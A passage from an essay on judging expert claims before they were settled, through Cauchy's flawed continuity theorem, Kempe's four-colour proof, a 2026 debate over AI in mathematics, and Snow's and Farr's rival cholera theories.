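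Even averaging the scores is a choice. Suppose one description scores 1 and 0.4 on two equally relevant claims, and another scores 0.6 on both. The first has the higher average, but an engineer who needs every component to be tolerably accurate should prefer the second, because its lowest score is higher. Romero suggests checking whether a ranking holds under all the reasonable scales and weights, and treating it as conditional on those choices if it doesn't.

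Such checks don't help if the measurement is wrong. In another of Romero's examples, the true value of a quantity is 100 units, but an undetected calibration fault makes the instrument read 110. With a scale of 100 units, the false claim "110" scores 1 and the true claim "100" scores 0.9. The scores swap once somebody corrects the fault. If assessors know about a fault but can't say how large its effect is, Romero advises them to withhold the score. If they don't know about the fault, they have no reason to withhold it, and repeating the measurement with the same instrument would only make them more confident in the wrong ranking.

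## Mathematics: Cauchy's false theorem and Kempe's failed proof

A valid proof settles a mathematical question for good, and it doesn't depend on instruments that could be miscalibrated. Mathematics is therefore a convenient place to start checking experts' judgments, because we can be about as sure of the right answers as in any field. But mathematicians have often had to decide what to believe before anyone had a valid proof, and sometimes they thought they had one when they didn't.

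They judged well in the case of the sum $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \frac1{16} + \cdots$, whose exact value had defeated several good mathematicians. In 1735 Leonhard Euler announced that it was $\pi^2/6$. He reached this by treating $\frac{\sin x}{x}$ as though it were a polynomial. A polynomial that equals 1 at $x=0$ is a product of factors, one for each root. The roots of $\frac{\sin x}{x}$ are $\pm\pi, \pm2\pi, \pm3\pi$ and so on, so Euler wrote

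$$\frac{\sin x}{x} = \left(1-\frac{x^2}{\pi^2}\right)\left(1-\frac{x^2}{4\pi^2}\right)\left(1-\frac{x^2}{9\pi^2}\right)\cdots$$

Mathematicians already knew that $\frac{\sin x}{x} = 1 - \frac{x^2}{6} + \cdots$. Multiplying out the product and comparing the $x^2$ terms gives $\frac{1}{\pi^2}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right) = \frac16$, and the result follows.

Nobody had shown that a function like this factorises as a polynomial does, and many functions don't. For example, $e^{x^2}\frac{\sin x}{x}$ has the same roots and also equals 1 at zero, but the coefficient of $x^2$ is $\frac56$. The same reasoning would make the sum $-5\pi^2/6$, which is impossible for a sum of positive numbers.

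Euler had stronger evidence for his result than the argument. He had already calculated the sum as 1.644934, and $\pi^2/6$ agrees to all six decimal places. His method also reproduced a series for $\pi/4$ that Leibniz had found by other means. A wrong formula would almost certainly have failed these tests. Euler published a proof without the doubtful step in the 1740s, and nineteenth-century mathematicians worked out when such factorisations are valid.

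### Cauchy's theorem and Abel's exception

Augustin-Louis Cauchy wanted to replace this kind of reasoning with strict proof. In his textbook *Cours d'Analyse* (1821), he insisted that a series has a sum only if it converges, meaning that its running totals approach a limit. The book also contains a theorem about continuous functions, whose graphs have no jumps. It states that if every term of a convergent series is a continuous function of $x$, the sum is continuous too.

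The claim looked safe because the sum of finitely many continuous functions is always continuous, and Cauchy supplied a short proof for the infinite case. He also needed the result to extend the binomial theorem, the formula for expanding $(1+x)^m$, from fractional values of $m$ to all real ones.

The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel remarked in a footnote in 1826 that the theorem "suffers exceptions", and gave the series

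$$\sin x - \tfrac12 \sin 2x + \tfrac13 \sin 3x - \cdots$$

Every term is continuous. For any $x$ strictly between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the series converges to $x/2$, so just below $\pi$ the sum is close to $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. At $\pi$ the sum is zero, because every term contains the sine of a whole multiple of $\pi$, which is zero. Just above $\pi$ the sum is close to $-1.57$. The graph therefore jumps at $\pi$, and again at every odd multiple of $\pi$.

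Sørensen (2010), in *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel*, traces the series to Joseph Fourier's 1822 book on heat and to a side result in a 1754 paper by Euler. A counterexample to Cauchy's theorem had thus been in print for decades before he stated it, but nobody had connected the two.

### The faulty step

nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, a page on a collaborative mathematics wiki, sets out Cauchy's argument in modern notation. Let $s(x)$ be the sum of the whole series and $s_n(x)$ the sum of its first $n$ terms. To show that $s$ is continuous, we need to show that $s(x+h)$ is close to $s(x)$ whenever $h$ is small. The difference splits into three parts:

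$$|s(x+h)-s(x)| \le |s(x+h)-s_n(x+h)| + |s_n(x+h)-s_n(x)| + |s_n(x)-s(x)|.$$

1. The last part is small if $n$ is large, because the series converges at $x$.
2. The middle part is small if $h$ is small, because $s_n$ is a finite sum of continuous functions.
3. The remaining part is small if $n$ is large, because the series converges at $x+h$.

Each statement is true by itself, but the proof needs one $n$ and one range of $h$ that satisfy them all. Suppose we choose $n$ to suit $x$, and then make $h$ small enough for that $n$. The series may converge more slowly at $x+h$ than at $x, so we may have to increase $n$. The larger $n$ may require a smaller $h$, but the series may converge even more slowly at the new $x+h$, so we might never find a pair that works.

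Abel's series behaves this way near $\pi$. At 0.1 below $\pi$, the sum of the first 10 terms is off by about 0.58, and the sum of the first thousand is off by less than 0.01. But at 0.001 below $\pi$, the sum of the first thousand terms is off by about 0.62. However many terms we take, the error is still that large at some points closer to $\pi$, even though the series converges at every one of them.

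Requiring *uniform convergence* repairs the proof and leaves the rest of Cauchy's argument unchanged. Uniform convergence means that for any tolerance there is a single $n$ beyond which the error is within that tolerance at every point of the interval. We can then choose $n$ before $h$, using a tolerance of $\varepsilon/3$, so that the two parts that measure error are each below $\varepsilon/3$ wherever $x+h$ falls. With $n$ fixed, we make $h$ small enough to bring the middle part below $\varepsilon/3$ too. The total is less than $\varepsilon$, so the sum is continuous.

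Mathematicians took a long time to find this repair. Sørensen reports that Abel's exception drew little response in the 1820s and 1830s. In 1847 George Stokes in Britain and Philipp von Seidel in Germany independently identified the kind of convergence that causes the trouble, Seidel by examining the proof. Cauchy returned to the theorem only in 1853, after remarks by French colleagues, and added a condition that closely resembles uniform convergence.

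Abel hadn't found the faulty step either. He limited himself to power series, $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \cdots$, and proved that their sums are continuous wherever they converge. He then replaced Cauchy's theorem with one about power series whose coefficients vary continuously with a second variable. Sørensen shows that its proof assumes a single bound for all nearby points, the same kind of assumption that made Cauchy's proof fail.

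Without the bound, Abel's replacement is also false. Abel had recognised that Cauchy's conclusion was false, but he repeated the mistake behind it. For a counterexample, suppose each coefficient is a narrow spike. The spikes don't overlap, their positions approach zero, and they grow tall enough to cancel the shrinking powers that multiply them. At most one coefficient is non-zero at any point, so the series always converges. But its sum reaches 1 at points arbitrarily close to zero and is 0 at zero, so it is not continuous there.

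Abel's broader judgment has lasted better. He knew that Cauchy's approach had produced a false theorem, but he still preferred it to its main rival, an older style that manipulated series by algebra and paid little attention to convergence. August Crelle, whose journal had printed Abel's paper, published his own proof of the binomial theorem in that older style in 1829, and at first didn't mention convergence at all. Later mathematicians agreed with Abel, and came to regard his proof of the theorem as the first that was both rigorous and general.

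### Lakatos, and whether the theorem was false

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used Cauchy's theorem to illustrate how he thought mathematics grows, in an essay reissued as *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015). In his account, someone makes a conjecture and offers a rough proof that breaks it into smaller claims, or lemmas. When a counterexample to the conjecture turns up, mathematicians search the proof for the "guilty lemma" that the counterexample also violates, which may be a hidden assumption. They state this lemma openly and add it to the theorem as a condition. They may then look for the same hidden lemma in other proofs and recheck results that relied on the old theorem. For Cauchy's theorem, the added condition was uniform convergence, a concept mathematicians found by analyzing the failed proof.

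Lakatos contrasted this with what he called exception-barring, in which mathematicians restrict a theorem to a domain where they expect no counterexamples, as Abel did with power series. Exception-barring saves many true results, but it doesn't explain why the others fail.

Lakatos's scheme describes the logic of the repair better than its history. The order of its steps suggests that people return to the proof because of the counterexample. But Sørensen finds no sign that Abel's exception was influential in the first half of the nineteenth century, and thinks other, probably independent, events revived interest in the theorem in the 1840s.

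Historians also disagree about whether Cauchy's theorem was false. Cauchy reasoned with infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. According to *Cauchy's continuum* (2011), most mathematicians used infinitesimals, and pictured a number line that contained them, until Karl Weierstrass and his followers began to recast the subject in about 1870. If "converges" requires convergence at these extra points as well as the ordinary ones, it is a much stronger condition.

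Cauchy's 1853 paper gives this reading some support. He required that the terms from $n$ onwards "always" add up to something infinitely small when $n$ is infinitely large. He then tested the series $\sin x + \frac12\sin 2x + \frac13\sin 3x + \cdots$, which is Abel's series with $\pi - x$ in place of $x$. At $x = 1/n$ he found that the remainder after $n$ terms is close to

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{\sin t}{t}\,dt \approx 0.62,$$

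and concluded that the series doesn't meet the condition. This is puzzling to a modern reader, since $1/n$ is a different point for each $n$. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, argue that it makes sense if $n$ is an infinite number and $1/n$ an infinitesimal one. Convergence at these extra points amounts to uniform convergence, so the 1853 theorem is true on their reading.

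Lakatos later partly changed his mind. According to nLab, he came to think it unhistorical to read Cauchy through either Weierstrass or the modern theory of infinitesimals, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. On his later view, Cauchy's $x$ was a variable that could move as $n$ grew. If a series has to converge along every such moving point, the theorem is again true.

The 1821 version is harder to defend. Robinson, quoted in *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), judged it correct if one adds uniform convergence or equicontinuity, a condition under which one choice of $h$ works for every $n$. Sørensen notes that Cauchy himself presented his 1853 paper as amending the theorem so that it no longer had exceptions. If Cauchy thought that Abel had misread him, he did not say so in the 27 years before that paper, a silence that *A two-track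 tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) calls curious. Bascelli and colleagues leave open whether he was changing the theorem in 1853 or clarifying it.

So how we grade Cauchy depends on how we translate his concepts into ours, a difficulty related to framework dependence. We can grade his readers without that translation, because Abel, like later mathematicians, took convergence to mean convergence at each ordinary point, and the theorem is false under that definition.

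### Kempe's colour chains

Unlike Cauchy's theorem, the one Kempe tried to prove was true, and only his proof was wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister and mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Countries that touch only at a corner may share a colour.

Kempe started from the fact that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. Suppose that some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with as few countries as possible. Shrink a country with at most five neighbours until it disappears. The remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. Now put the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, it can have the fourth. The difficult case is when they use all four.

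Suppose first that it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in clockwise order. The red neighbour and every country connected to it by a path of red and green countries form a red–green *Kempe chain*. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid colouring, because no country bordering the chain is red or green.

- If the chain doesn't include the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green, and the restored country can be red.
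- If it does include the green neighbour, the chain and the restored country together form a closed ring, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow one on the other. A blue–yellow chain that starts at the blue neighbour can't cross the ring to reach the yellow one. Swapping its colours turns the blue neighbour yellow, and the restored country can be blue.

This part of the proof is correct. The mistake is in the case of five neighbours, where one colour must appear twice. Suppose the neighbours are blue, red, green, yellow and red in clockwise order. If the blue–green chain from the blue neighbour does not reach the green one, or the blue–yellow chain does not reach the yellow one, a single swap frees blue as before. Otherwise, each chain forms a ring with the restored country. The blue–green ring separates the first red neighbour from the yellow one, so Kempe swapped red and yellow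 in the chain starting at that red neighbour. The blue–yellow ring separates the second red neighbour from the green one, so he swapped red and green in the chain starting there. He concluded that neither neighbour was still red and gave red to the restored country.

Either swap is harmless alone, but making both may not be. The two rings can cross at a blue country further away. A yellow country in one swapped chain can then border a green country in the other, and the two swaps turn both countries red.

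Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, eleven years after Kempe's paper, with a map of 25 countries on which the double swap fails. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map, so it refuted a step in Kempe's proof but not the theorem. Abel's series, by contrast, showed that Cauchy's conclusion was false, but nobody identified the faulty step for another 21 years.

Heawood also used the valid part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are enough for every map. With five colours available, a country with five neighbours is a problem only if all five have different colours. In that case, one swap always frees a colour, by the same reasoning that works for four neighbours. Heawood went on to study maps on other surfaces, and showed that seven colours are enough on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

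Mathematicians had trusted Kempe's proof because it was clear and ingenious, and because nobody could draw a map that needed five colours. Peter Guthrie Tait added another proof in 1880, which might have looked like confirmation, but Julius Petersen found a gap in it in 1891. Four colours are enough, as the experts believed, but they were wrong to think anyone had proved it. After 1890 they still had good reason to believe the theorem, since four colours had been enough for every map anyone had tried.

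Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using Kempe's plan. In place of the country with five neighbours, they compiled a list of nearly two thousand arrangements of several countries and showed that any smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that each arrangement could be removed and put back, with chain swaps where necessary, so no such map can exist. Some mathematicians were reluctant to accept a proof that nobody could check by hand. In the 1990s another team reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal version in Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from fixed logical rules. Anyone relying on this version must still trust Coq's core and confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but both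 are far easier to inspect than the original calculation.

### What made the failures useful

Grading only on conclusions, or only on whether a proof is complete and valid, would miss what turned out to be valuable. The first method would pass Kempe and fail Cauchy, and the second, whether used by a journal referee or an AI system, would fail both, along with Euler's first argument.

In both cases the error was confined to one step. A critic could produce a specific series or map on which that step failed, but most of the argument survived, including a method that others could use. Textbooks still prove the corrected version of Cauchy's theorem by splitting the difference into the same three parts, and the 1976 proof depends on Kempe's chains. Both arguments also established weaker but true results. Cauchy's established continuity under uniform convergence, and Kempe's established the five-colour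 theorem.

This suggests measuring how close a proof is to being valid by how much it would take to repair it, but that is hard to estimate in advance. Cauchy's proof needed one extra condition. Kempe's mistake looked at least as small, since it affected one combination of swaps in one case, but the repair took 86 years and a computer. A mathematician in 1890 who called Kempe's proof nearly complete would have been right about the strategy but would have badly underestimated the remaining work. We also can't infer from two famous cases how often failed proofs turn out to be useful.

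### The Italian school

Mathematicians can find a local error only if the argument is explicit enough to show where the error is. Between about 1885 and 1935, an Italian school led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi made great advances in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. They relied heavily on geometrical intuition developed by working through many examples. Much of this intuition was excellent, and Enriques's classification of surfaces, for example, largely survived when later mathematicians proved it by stricter methods.

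Over time, however, the school's members came to accept arguments that outsiders couldn't check, and some of the results were false. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where the surface narrows like the meeting point of two cones. Wolf Barth later constructed one with 65, and other mathematicians proved that 65 is the maximum. In 1968 David Mumford disproved a more central claim of Severi's, about how points on a surface can be grouped into families.

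The false results were harmful mainly because they looked just like the true ones, which came from the same respected people and used the same kind of informal argument. Many of these arguments depended on what happens for a "general" choice of curve or point, and a reader without the author's intuition could not tell whether the author had overlooked a troublesome special case. By contrast, Heawood could refute Kempe with a map because Kempe had said exactly which colours to swap.

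Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, surveyed the school's work in a 1935 book and became convinced that the proofs needed rebuilding. He, André Weil and others then corrected the errors by giving the subject new foundations in modern algebra. Their work confirmed many of the Italian results, so the school's intuition had been real evidence of truth, but its members had lost the means of finding out when their intuition was wrong.

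### Problems as a proxy for understanding

These cases also raise the question of what a proof is for. Kempe's paper achieved nothing if a proof's only purpose is to establish that a statement is true. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, took a broader view in a declaration on 11 September 2026. Tao (2026), who also signed it, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field a week earlier, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

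The medallists hold that solving problems is a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying until they were fit for a student's textbook. AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks and often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work. The medallists accept that AI could improve mathematical understanding, but they fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster will damage the process that creates it.

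The history of Cauchy's theorem supports part of this argument. If a machine had established in 1821 that the theorem was false, mathematicians would have known this before Abel showed it in 1826. But they would still have lacked the concept of uniform convergence, which came from working out why the proof failed.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences between successive cubes, then differences between those differences, and so on. He found that for $n$th powers this always leads to the constant $n!$. For the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64, the differences are 7, 19 and 37, then 12 and 18, and finally 6, which is $3!$. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him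 understand polynomials when he studied them later.

Gowers objects to treating understanding as the only proper goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems for their own sake and value understanding as a means to that end, while others have the opposite priorities. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers, who include himself, that their temperament is wrong.

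Proofs and Prompts published two further replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and on proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen thinks that building on computer-verified, machine-made proofs would simply extend this practice. The four-colour theorem is a precedent, since mathematicians have used it for decades although nobody can follow every case. It also shows a drawback of such proofs, because the long list of cases gives little sense of why four colours are enough.

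M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, shares the medallists' view of what mathematics is for but thinks they are blaming the wrong party. Universities count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. He argues that mathematicians built a system that rewards output, so it is strange to complain when machines become very efficient at producing it. He wishes the medallists had used their standing to press for a different system of rewards.

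Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that such a system might give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. This would reward something closer to what the medallists want, but it would also be harder to judge. A program such as Coq can check a proof, but expert readers must judge whether an explanation is compelling, and expert readers once found Severi's arguments compelling too.

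## Medicine: two theories of cholera in Victorian London

Physicians rarely get anything as conclusive as Heawood's map. In the mid-nineteenth century they were trying to explain cholera, which killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1849, often within a day of the first clear symptoms. Most of their evidence was counts of deaths in districts that differed in many ways.

People catch cholera by swallowing a bacterium, usually in water contaminated with the faeces of earlier patients. Robert Koch identified the bacterium in 1884. Thirty years earlier, William Farr, England's leading medical statistician, believed that people mostly inhaled the cause of cholera, while John Snow, a London doctor known for his work on anaesthetics, believed that they swallowed it. Snow was right, yet doctors in the 1850s regarded Farr's work as definitive and Snow's as ingenious but flawed, according to *The changing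 assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies* (Eyler, 2001).

### Farr's elevation law

Farr worked at the General Register Office, which recorded deaths in England and Wales. His 1852 report on the epidemic of 1848–49 had 300 pages of tables, charts and maps. In it he compared cholera deaths with age, sex, temperature, rainfall, wind, crowding and the value of property.

William Farr thought that each epidemic disease had its own material cause, and he called the one for cholera "cholerine". He believed it was organic but not alive, and that it acted in the blood somewhat like a ferment. He thought such materials usually entered the body through the lungs, in the foul air (*miasma*) that rose from rotting matter. This air would be thickest over the low, damp, dirty ground beside the Thames and thinner higher up.

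Deaths in London followed the same pattern so closely that Farr could write a formula for them:

$$C = C'\,\frac{e' + a}{e + a}$$

Here $C$ and $C'$ are the cholera deaths per 10,000 people in two places, $e$ and $e'$ are the places' heights in feet above the Thames at high water, and $a$ is 12.8. Districts at about 90 feet had 22 deaths per 10,000 people, so the formula gives $22 \times 102.8/22.8$, or about 99, for districts at 10 feet. The actual figure was 102. Eyler gives Farr's full comparison.

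| Height (feet) | Predicted deaths per 10,000 | Observed deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

Farr interpreted the constant as how far above the ground Londoners' houses kept them, about 13 feet on average. On that reading, deaths were inversely proportional to the height at which people lived.

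The law also held up on new data. Liverpool's medical officer found that it worked there. *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation* (1854) reports that in the smaller London epidemic of 1853, deaths per 100,000 were 31 below 20 feet, and 16, 11, 4 and 3 in successive 20-foot bands above that. Marylebone was the only exception. *Results of the Cholera in 1854* (1855) reports that an insurer could have used the 1849 figures to set premiums for 1854, charging £12 for a £1,000 policy on someone living below 20 feet and £2 for the same policy on someone living above 100 feet. These results make it unlikely that Farr's formula succeeded only because it was tailored to old data, but he was still wrong about the cause.

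### How a false cause can fit so well

Low ground in London tended to have dirty water. The Thames received the sewage of more than two million people, and the companies serving the low districts south of the river pumped their water from it in the middle of the city. Many higher districts got their water from further upstream or from other rivers.

Suppose height has no effect, and cholera kills 150 in 10,000 of the people who drink contaminated water and 15 in 10,000 of everyone else. If 80% of people on the lowest ground drink the contaminated water, 30% of those halfway up and 5% of those at the top, the death rates will be about 123, 56 and 22 per 10,000. A statistician who knows only the heights and death rates will see deaths fall as height rises, and a formula fitted to that pattern will keep predicting deaths as long as the contaminated water stays on the low ground. But if a company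 pipes clean water to everyone in the lowest district, the death rate there will drop to 15 per 10,000, even though the ground is no higher. Height only stands in for the cause here, as a laboratory value can stand in for survival in a drug trial.

One of Farr's examples illustrates the overlap. In the parish of Lambeth, deaths per 10,000 fell from 163 near the river to 90 at Kennington, 55 at Brixton and 5 at Norwood, the highest part. Farr wrote that this was "not accidental". But Snow pointed out in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) that no water company served Norwood in 1849. People at the top of the hill therefore weren't drinking the piped Thames water that many at the bottom drank.

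The averages also hid large differences between districts at similar heights. Extracts from Farr's report in the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation* (1852) list nine districts that lay below the high-water mark or within a few feet of it. Their death rates ranged from 68 to 205 per 10,000. Westminster had the lowest rate. Farr noted that it got its water from the Chelsea Company, while the other eight relied on the Southwark and Lambeth companies. Snow later argued that the Chelsea Company's filters and settling reservoirs had made its water safer.

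Farr also grouped all the districts by water supply. Deaths per 10,000 were 15 where the water came from the Thames at Kew and Hammersmith, 48 where it came from smaller rivers, and 123 where it came from the Thames between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge. He had published good evidence for Snow's theory in the same report as the elevation law. But he could explain this evidence without supposing that people swallowed the cause of cholera, because dirty water also gives off vapour. Using an estimate from the Royal Observatory, he calculated that about four million gallons evaporated from London's stretch of the Thames every day. Both theories implied more deaths near dirty water, so the higher death rates there couldn't be used to decide between them.

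### Snow's evidence

Snow had formed his theory by 1849, before he had much evidence about how cholera spread. Most epidemic diseases began with general symptoms such as fever, but cholera began in the gut, so he inferred that its cause acted there and that people must have swallowed it. By analogy with smallpox and syphilis, he argued that the cause multiplied inside the patient. It would then leave in the faeces and reach new victims on soiled hands, in food or in water.

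In September 1854 cholera broke out violently around Broad Street in Soho, and Snow suspected the public pump. He asked about 73 people who had died nearby and learned that 61 had drunk the pump water and six hadn't. He could find out nothing about the other six. A widow in Hampstead, where there was no cholera, had also died. She preferred the Broad Street water and had a bottle brought by cart. Her niece drank some on a visit, went home to a healthy part of Islington, and died too.

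The outbreak had mostly subsided before the pump handle was removed. New attacks had fallen from 143 on 1 September to 12 on the 8th, the day the handle came off, and Snow himself wrote that it was impossible to tell whether the well was still dangerous by then. The popular version of the story still credits him with ending the outbreak by having the handle removed.

Snow's larger study compared the customers of two water companies in South London. In 1849 both the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company pumped from the Thames in central London. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, above the city's sewage. The two companies had once competed house by house, so in 16 sub-districts their pipes ran down the same streets and next-door neighbours often drank different water. About 300,000 people lived in these sub-districts, and Snow realised that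 their divided water supply was a ready-made experiment.

When cholera returned in 1854, he went from door to door to find out who supplied the houses where people had caught it. An assistant covered some districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall served, and local registrars took over the inquiries after seven weeks. *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* gives these results:

| Period | Deaths, Southwark and Vauxhall | Deaths, Lambeth | Deaths per 10,000 houses | Snow's comparison |
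|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 286 | 14 | 71 and 5 | 14 times |
| First seven weeks | 1,263 | 98 | 315 and 37 | 8 to 9 times |
| Next seven weeks | 2,353 | 302 | 537 and 115 | nearly 5 times |

The figure 537 seems to be a mistake. Southwark and Vauxhall supplied 40,046 houses, so 2,353 deaths is about 588 per 10,000 houses, and the last ratio is slightly more than five. Snow thought the gap narrowed because cholera also spread from person to person among Lambeth customers as the epidemic went on.

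### The faults in the South London study

In his *Review of Snow's Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), the physician and cholera expert Edmund Parkes found serious faults in these figures. He first assumed that they came from the mixed area, but on rereading he realised that they covered everywhere the two companies operated. The Lambeth Company served healthy, high places such as Streatham, while Southwark and Vauxhall served most of the poorest, lowest and marshiest part of London. The comparison was therefore affected by differences in height and wealth that would have been removed by comparing only the mixed streets. Snow had also counted houses instead of people, so one company's rate could have been higher because its houses were more crowded.

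Snow had meant to compare neighbours, but he didn't know how many houses each company supplied in the mixed area. The historian Peter Vinten-Johansen suggests in *Historiographical Unpacking* that Snow waited for these numbers as long as his publisher allowed and then used the totals he had. Snow published the intended analysis only in 1856, after a report by John Simon, a senior public health official, supplied most of the missing figures.

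Parkes pointed out that without those numbers, readers could not tell whether the Lambeth Company supplied only a tenth of the mixed area, in which case few deaths among its customers would mean little. Snow could have given a rough answer from figures in his own book. The Registrar-General estimated, from the number of houses, that the company served about 174,000 people. Only about 19,000 people lived in the four sub-districts where it had no competitor, so at least 155,000 of its customers must have lived in the mixed area, where they made up about half the population. In the first seven weeks, 525 people in the mixed area died in Southwark and Vauxhall houses and 94 in Lambeth houses. The death rate there was therefore probably at least five times as high among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers as among Lambeth's.

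Parkes also distrusted Snow's way of identifying the water. Many tenants didn't know which company supplied them, so Snow tested samples for salt. He had found 37.9 grains per gallon in Southwark and Vauxhall water and 0.95 in Lambeth water, and wrote that he could distinguish the two with "perfect certainty". But other chemists had found only 1.99 grains in Southwark and Vauxhall water in January 1851. Some of the salt was seawater, which reached the company's intake after long dry spells, so in a wet summer the test could have failed completely. Parkes reasonably asked whether the salt level had been low on some of the days when Snow took samples. It probably wasn't, since hardly any rain fell from early August to mid-September 1854, but Snow hadn't checked the river at the time.

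### Why competent doctors preferred Farr

Parkes found the Broad Street evidence weak as well. Nobody had shown that anything had contaminated the well, and its water looked cleaner than water from some nearby pumps. The outbreak had faded while people could still use the pump. The deaths were spread in a rough circle, which suggested bad air to Parkes. Soho also had so many pumps that almost any outbreak would have had one near its centre. Only the Hampstead case impressed him, and he called it "certainly unanswerable" unless it contained some fallacy.

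Parkes also thought Snow explained away awkward facts too easily. In an earlier outbreak at Albion Terrace in Wandsworth, some nurses caught cholera although they hadn't drunk the suspect water. Snow suggested that they had swallowed traces of the patients' faeces or eaten food prepared with the water. When the Broad Street water looked clean, Snow concluded that a tiny amount of cholera matter must be enough to cause the disease. Parkes objected that, by this reasoning, nobody could ever rule out water as the cause.

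There was direct evidence against Snow too. Parkes later recalled that in 1832 people had tasted and drunk the discharges of cholera patients without falling ill, and that the women who washed patients' linen weren't especially affected. Snow answered one such case by suggesting that a very large dose might prevent the disease, just as a sack of grain tipped into one hole might produce no crop. This was a poor explanation. Many infected people have no symptoms, and stomach acid kills many of the bacteria, but neither man could have known this.

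Parkes unfairly described Snow as believing that cholera spread only through water, although Snow had also written about hands and food. But Snow did insist on a single cause, while most doctors then explained epidemics by several causes acting together. Farr's approach suited them much better because he had considered many possible influences and his law agreed with what they already believed about foul air.

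The government's scientific committee on the 1854 epidemic, which included Farr, took a middle position in its *Report of the Committee for Scientific Inquiries* (General Board of Health, 1855). Eyler writes that the committee accepted contaminated water as a contributing cause but rejected Snow's claim that the water carried a specific poison from earlier patients. Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues (1998) quote a passage in which the members thought it probable that the infection could grow in either air or water.

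By 1855 the two sides agreed on more than later legend suggests. Snow wrote that nearly all the medical journals accepted that water affected the number of cholera deaths. Most doctors still rejected his explanation of how.

This remaining disagreement had practical consequences. People who feared foul air had good reason to remove sewage from houses as fast as possible, wherever it went next. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (2021) describes how towns banned cesspits for a time and sent their refuse straight into rivers. Snow thought the switch from cesspools to water closets was the main reason the Thames was much dirtier in 1849 than in 1832. Farr was more cautious than his theory required. In 1852 he repeated Snow's advice to avoid sewage-contaminated water and wash hands, and wrote that nobody could prudently neglect it.

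Snow also made large mistakes when he extended his theory to other diseases. He suggested that drinking water might also spread typhoid, yellow fever, plague and intermittent fever, which was mostly malaria. He was right about typhoid, but mosquitoes spread yellow fever and malaria, and plague usually reaches people through fleas. Parkes dismissed the evidence for all four as slight.

### How Farr changed his mind

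Farr had taken Snow's theory seriously from the start. In his 1852 report, he called it in many respects the most important theory of cholera yet proposed, and left open whether the disease spread through water, contact or some other channel. When cholera returned in 1853, he had the Register Office ask the water companies where they drew their water, how they filtered it, and whether anything had changed since the last epidemic.

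The replies drew his attention to the Lambeth Company's move. Districts that both companies supplied had 61 deaths per 100,000, against 94 in those that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied. Farr didn't think this was decisive. According to *Historiographical Unpacking*, he wrote that a proper test needed two groups living at the same elevation, with equal space, means and occupations, who differed only in their water. He doubted that London had such groups, because the poorest people generally lived on the lowest ground and drank the worst water. Snow then worked out that the streets both companies supplied came close to meeting these conditions.

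In August 1854 Snow showed Farr his first results, from two sub-districts in Kennington. Of 44 cholera deaths, 38 were in houses supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall company and four were in houses supplied by the Lambeth company. Farr arranged for registrars across South London to record the water supply for every cholera death from then on. He later wrote that cholerine spread largely through water "as well as through other channels", but he still thought it entered the body mainly through the lungs, as vapour from cisterns, taps and drains.

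By 1866 Snow was dead and most of London's medical officers still doubted his theory, but that year's epidemic persuaded Farr. He soon noticed that deaths were concentrated among customers of the East London Waterworks Company, and he pressed for an investigation. Officials discovered that the company had been illegally pumping water from an old reservoir at Old Ford, which sewage from West Ham had contaminated. Death rates were very high only in this company's area, especially where people drank from that reservoir. Deaths also fell unusually quickly, which Farr attributed to changes the company made once its customers' death rate became public.

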